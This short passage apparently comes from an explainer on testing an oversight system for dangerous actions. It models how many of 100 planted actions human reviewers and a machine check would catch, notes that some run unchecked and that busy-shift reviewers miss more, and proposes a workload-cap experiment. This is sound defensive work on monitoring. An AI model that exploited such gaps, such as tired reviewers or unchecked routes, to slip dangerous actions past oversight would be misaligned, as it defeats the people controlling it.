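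The company also has to test whether dangerous actions reach the reviewers. It runs 100 of them through the system in a copy of its environment. Suppose 50 go to a person, 45 go to the machine check and 5 run unchecked. If reviewers catch 60% late in a busy shift and the machine check blocks 85%, the system stops about 68 of the 100. Restoring the reviewers' catch rate to 80% would stop ten more, while improving the machine check to 95% would stop only four or five more, so the company should start with the reviewers' workload. It could cap prompts at 40 per reviewer on a random half of the busy days. It could then plant errors among each reviewer's last ten prompts and compare how many the reviewers catch with and without the cap.
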